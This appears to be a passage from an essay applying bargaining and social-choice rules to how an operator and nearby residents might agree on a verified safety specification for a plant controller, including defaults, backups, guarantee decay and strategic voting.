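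The parties can probably agree to treat everyone alike, avoid waste and let each side block what it finds intolerable. The first two conditions exclude none of the four specifications, but the third removes S1 and S4. That leaves less to disagree about, because the operator's gain differs by 7 between S2 and S3, compared with 25 between S1 and S4. The residents' gain differs by 4 instead of 13.

With only S2 and S3 left, the utilitarian rule picks S2, and the Nash and maximin rules pick S3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks S2 only if it still measures gains against the original 40 and 15, so the operator will insist on those figures. If neither side gives way, they could lift their ban on drawing lots and toss a coin. The operator would then expect only 3.5 less than if it got its way, and the residents only 2 less than if they got theirs. A veil-of-ignorance exercise might make both sides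 more willing to accept the result, as it did in one of Weidinger and colleagues' studies.

The choice also depends on what happens if the parties disagree. They have assumed that the present controller stays, which is worse for both of them than any of the specifications. If S4 applied until they agreed on something else, the residents would have no reason to agree, and if S1 applied, the operator would have none. A regulator might instead close the plant until they agreed. Suppose closure would be worth −30 to the operator and, because the fumes would stop, 6 to the residents. S1 would then be excluded because it gives the residents less than closure does. The Nash products would be 228 for S2, 400 for S3 and 405 for S4, so the rule that picked S3 would now pick S4.

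Engineers also need a default. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup that takes over if monitoring shows that the world model is wrong, because simply switching a system off may be dangerous. The parties should agree on the backup when they agree on the default, since an operator who could run S1 as a "temporary" backup would have little reason to compromise.

A guarantee weakens over time. If the world model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given day, a guarantee that the controller never violates its specification has at least a 97% chance of holding over a month, but only 69% over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

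A review could also reopen the bargain. Under the Nash rule, S3 beats S2 by only 280 to 270. If new data cut the operator's gain under S3 from 20 to 19, the product would fall to 266 and the rule would select S2, reducing the residents' gain by 4. The operator holds most of the data on its own costs. The parties could require a larger change before switching and have the figures checked independently. They also need a rule for amending the procedure, which should be harder to change than the specification.

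### When everyone can compute the result

A better world model lets each party find out more before it agrees to anything. Dalrymple and colleagues want outsiders to be able to examine the model's assumptions, because that makes the guarantee trustworthy. But this openness also removes the uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock expected to help people agree.

When the plant faced a series of production and heating decisions, the residents accepted the utilitarian rule as long as no more than about 62% of the decisions favoured the operator. For a single decision, the same limit applies to the probability that it favours the operator, if the parties have only a forecast. If a better forecast raises that probability from 60% to 70%, the residents stop supporting the utilitarian rule. In that case, the better forecast makes the specification easier to verify but the rule harder to agree on.

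Fixing the rule before anyone builds the model would hide only some results from the parties, such as whether the Nash rule picks S2 or S3, which a difference of one unit can decide. They would still know that the residents want tighter limits than the operator does, and that maximin would probably serve the residents better than the utilitarian rule. Even if a regulator adopted one procedure for every plant in the country, a chemical company would be on the operator's side each time. People who might one day live near some plants and work for or own shares in others would be less certain which procedure would benefit them, so they would be better placed to choose it than either party.

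Foresight also makes it easier to cheat. Dong and colleagues assume that voters report truthfully. Suppose each side has one vote, the parties use the approval-weighted variant, and the Nash rule chooses among whatever is left. If both sides are honest, the result is S3. The operator can get S2 instead by pretending to disapprove of S3, which blocks it. The residents could respond by pretending to disapprove of S2, but then no option would remain and both sides would be left with the present controller. If the operator commits first, the residents do better to accept S2 and get 10 than to retaliate and get nothing. A verifier can't prevent this, because it checks the controller, not whether the parties report their preferences truthfully.

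However, a model of the plant does not predict what will happen if the talks fail. Suppose that a court would then impose either S1 or S4, and both parties put the chance of S1 at the same figure. Each will accept a settlement if it offers more than the court is expected to:

| Settlement | Operator accepts if the chance of S1 is | Residents accept if the chance of S1 is | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
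| S2 | Below 48% | Above 38% | 38% to 48% |
| S3 | Below 20% | Above 8% | 8% to 20% |

Between 20% and 38%, a suitably weighted draw between S2 and S3 would satisfy both. So parties who know exactly what each rule would give them may still agree, if neither is confident of winning in court and they judge their chances similarly. If the operator puts the chance of S1 at 60% and the residents put it at 10%, no settlement will satisfy both, even if they agree on every number in the world model.
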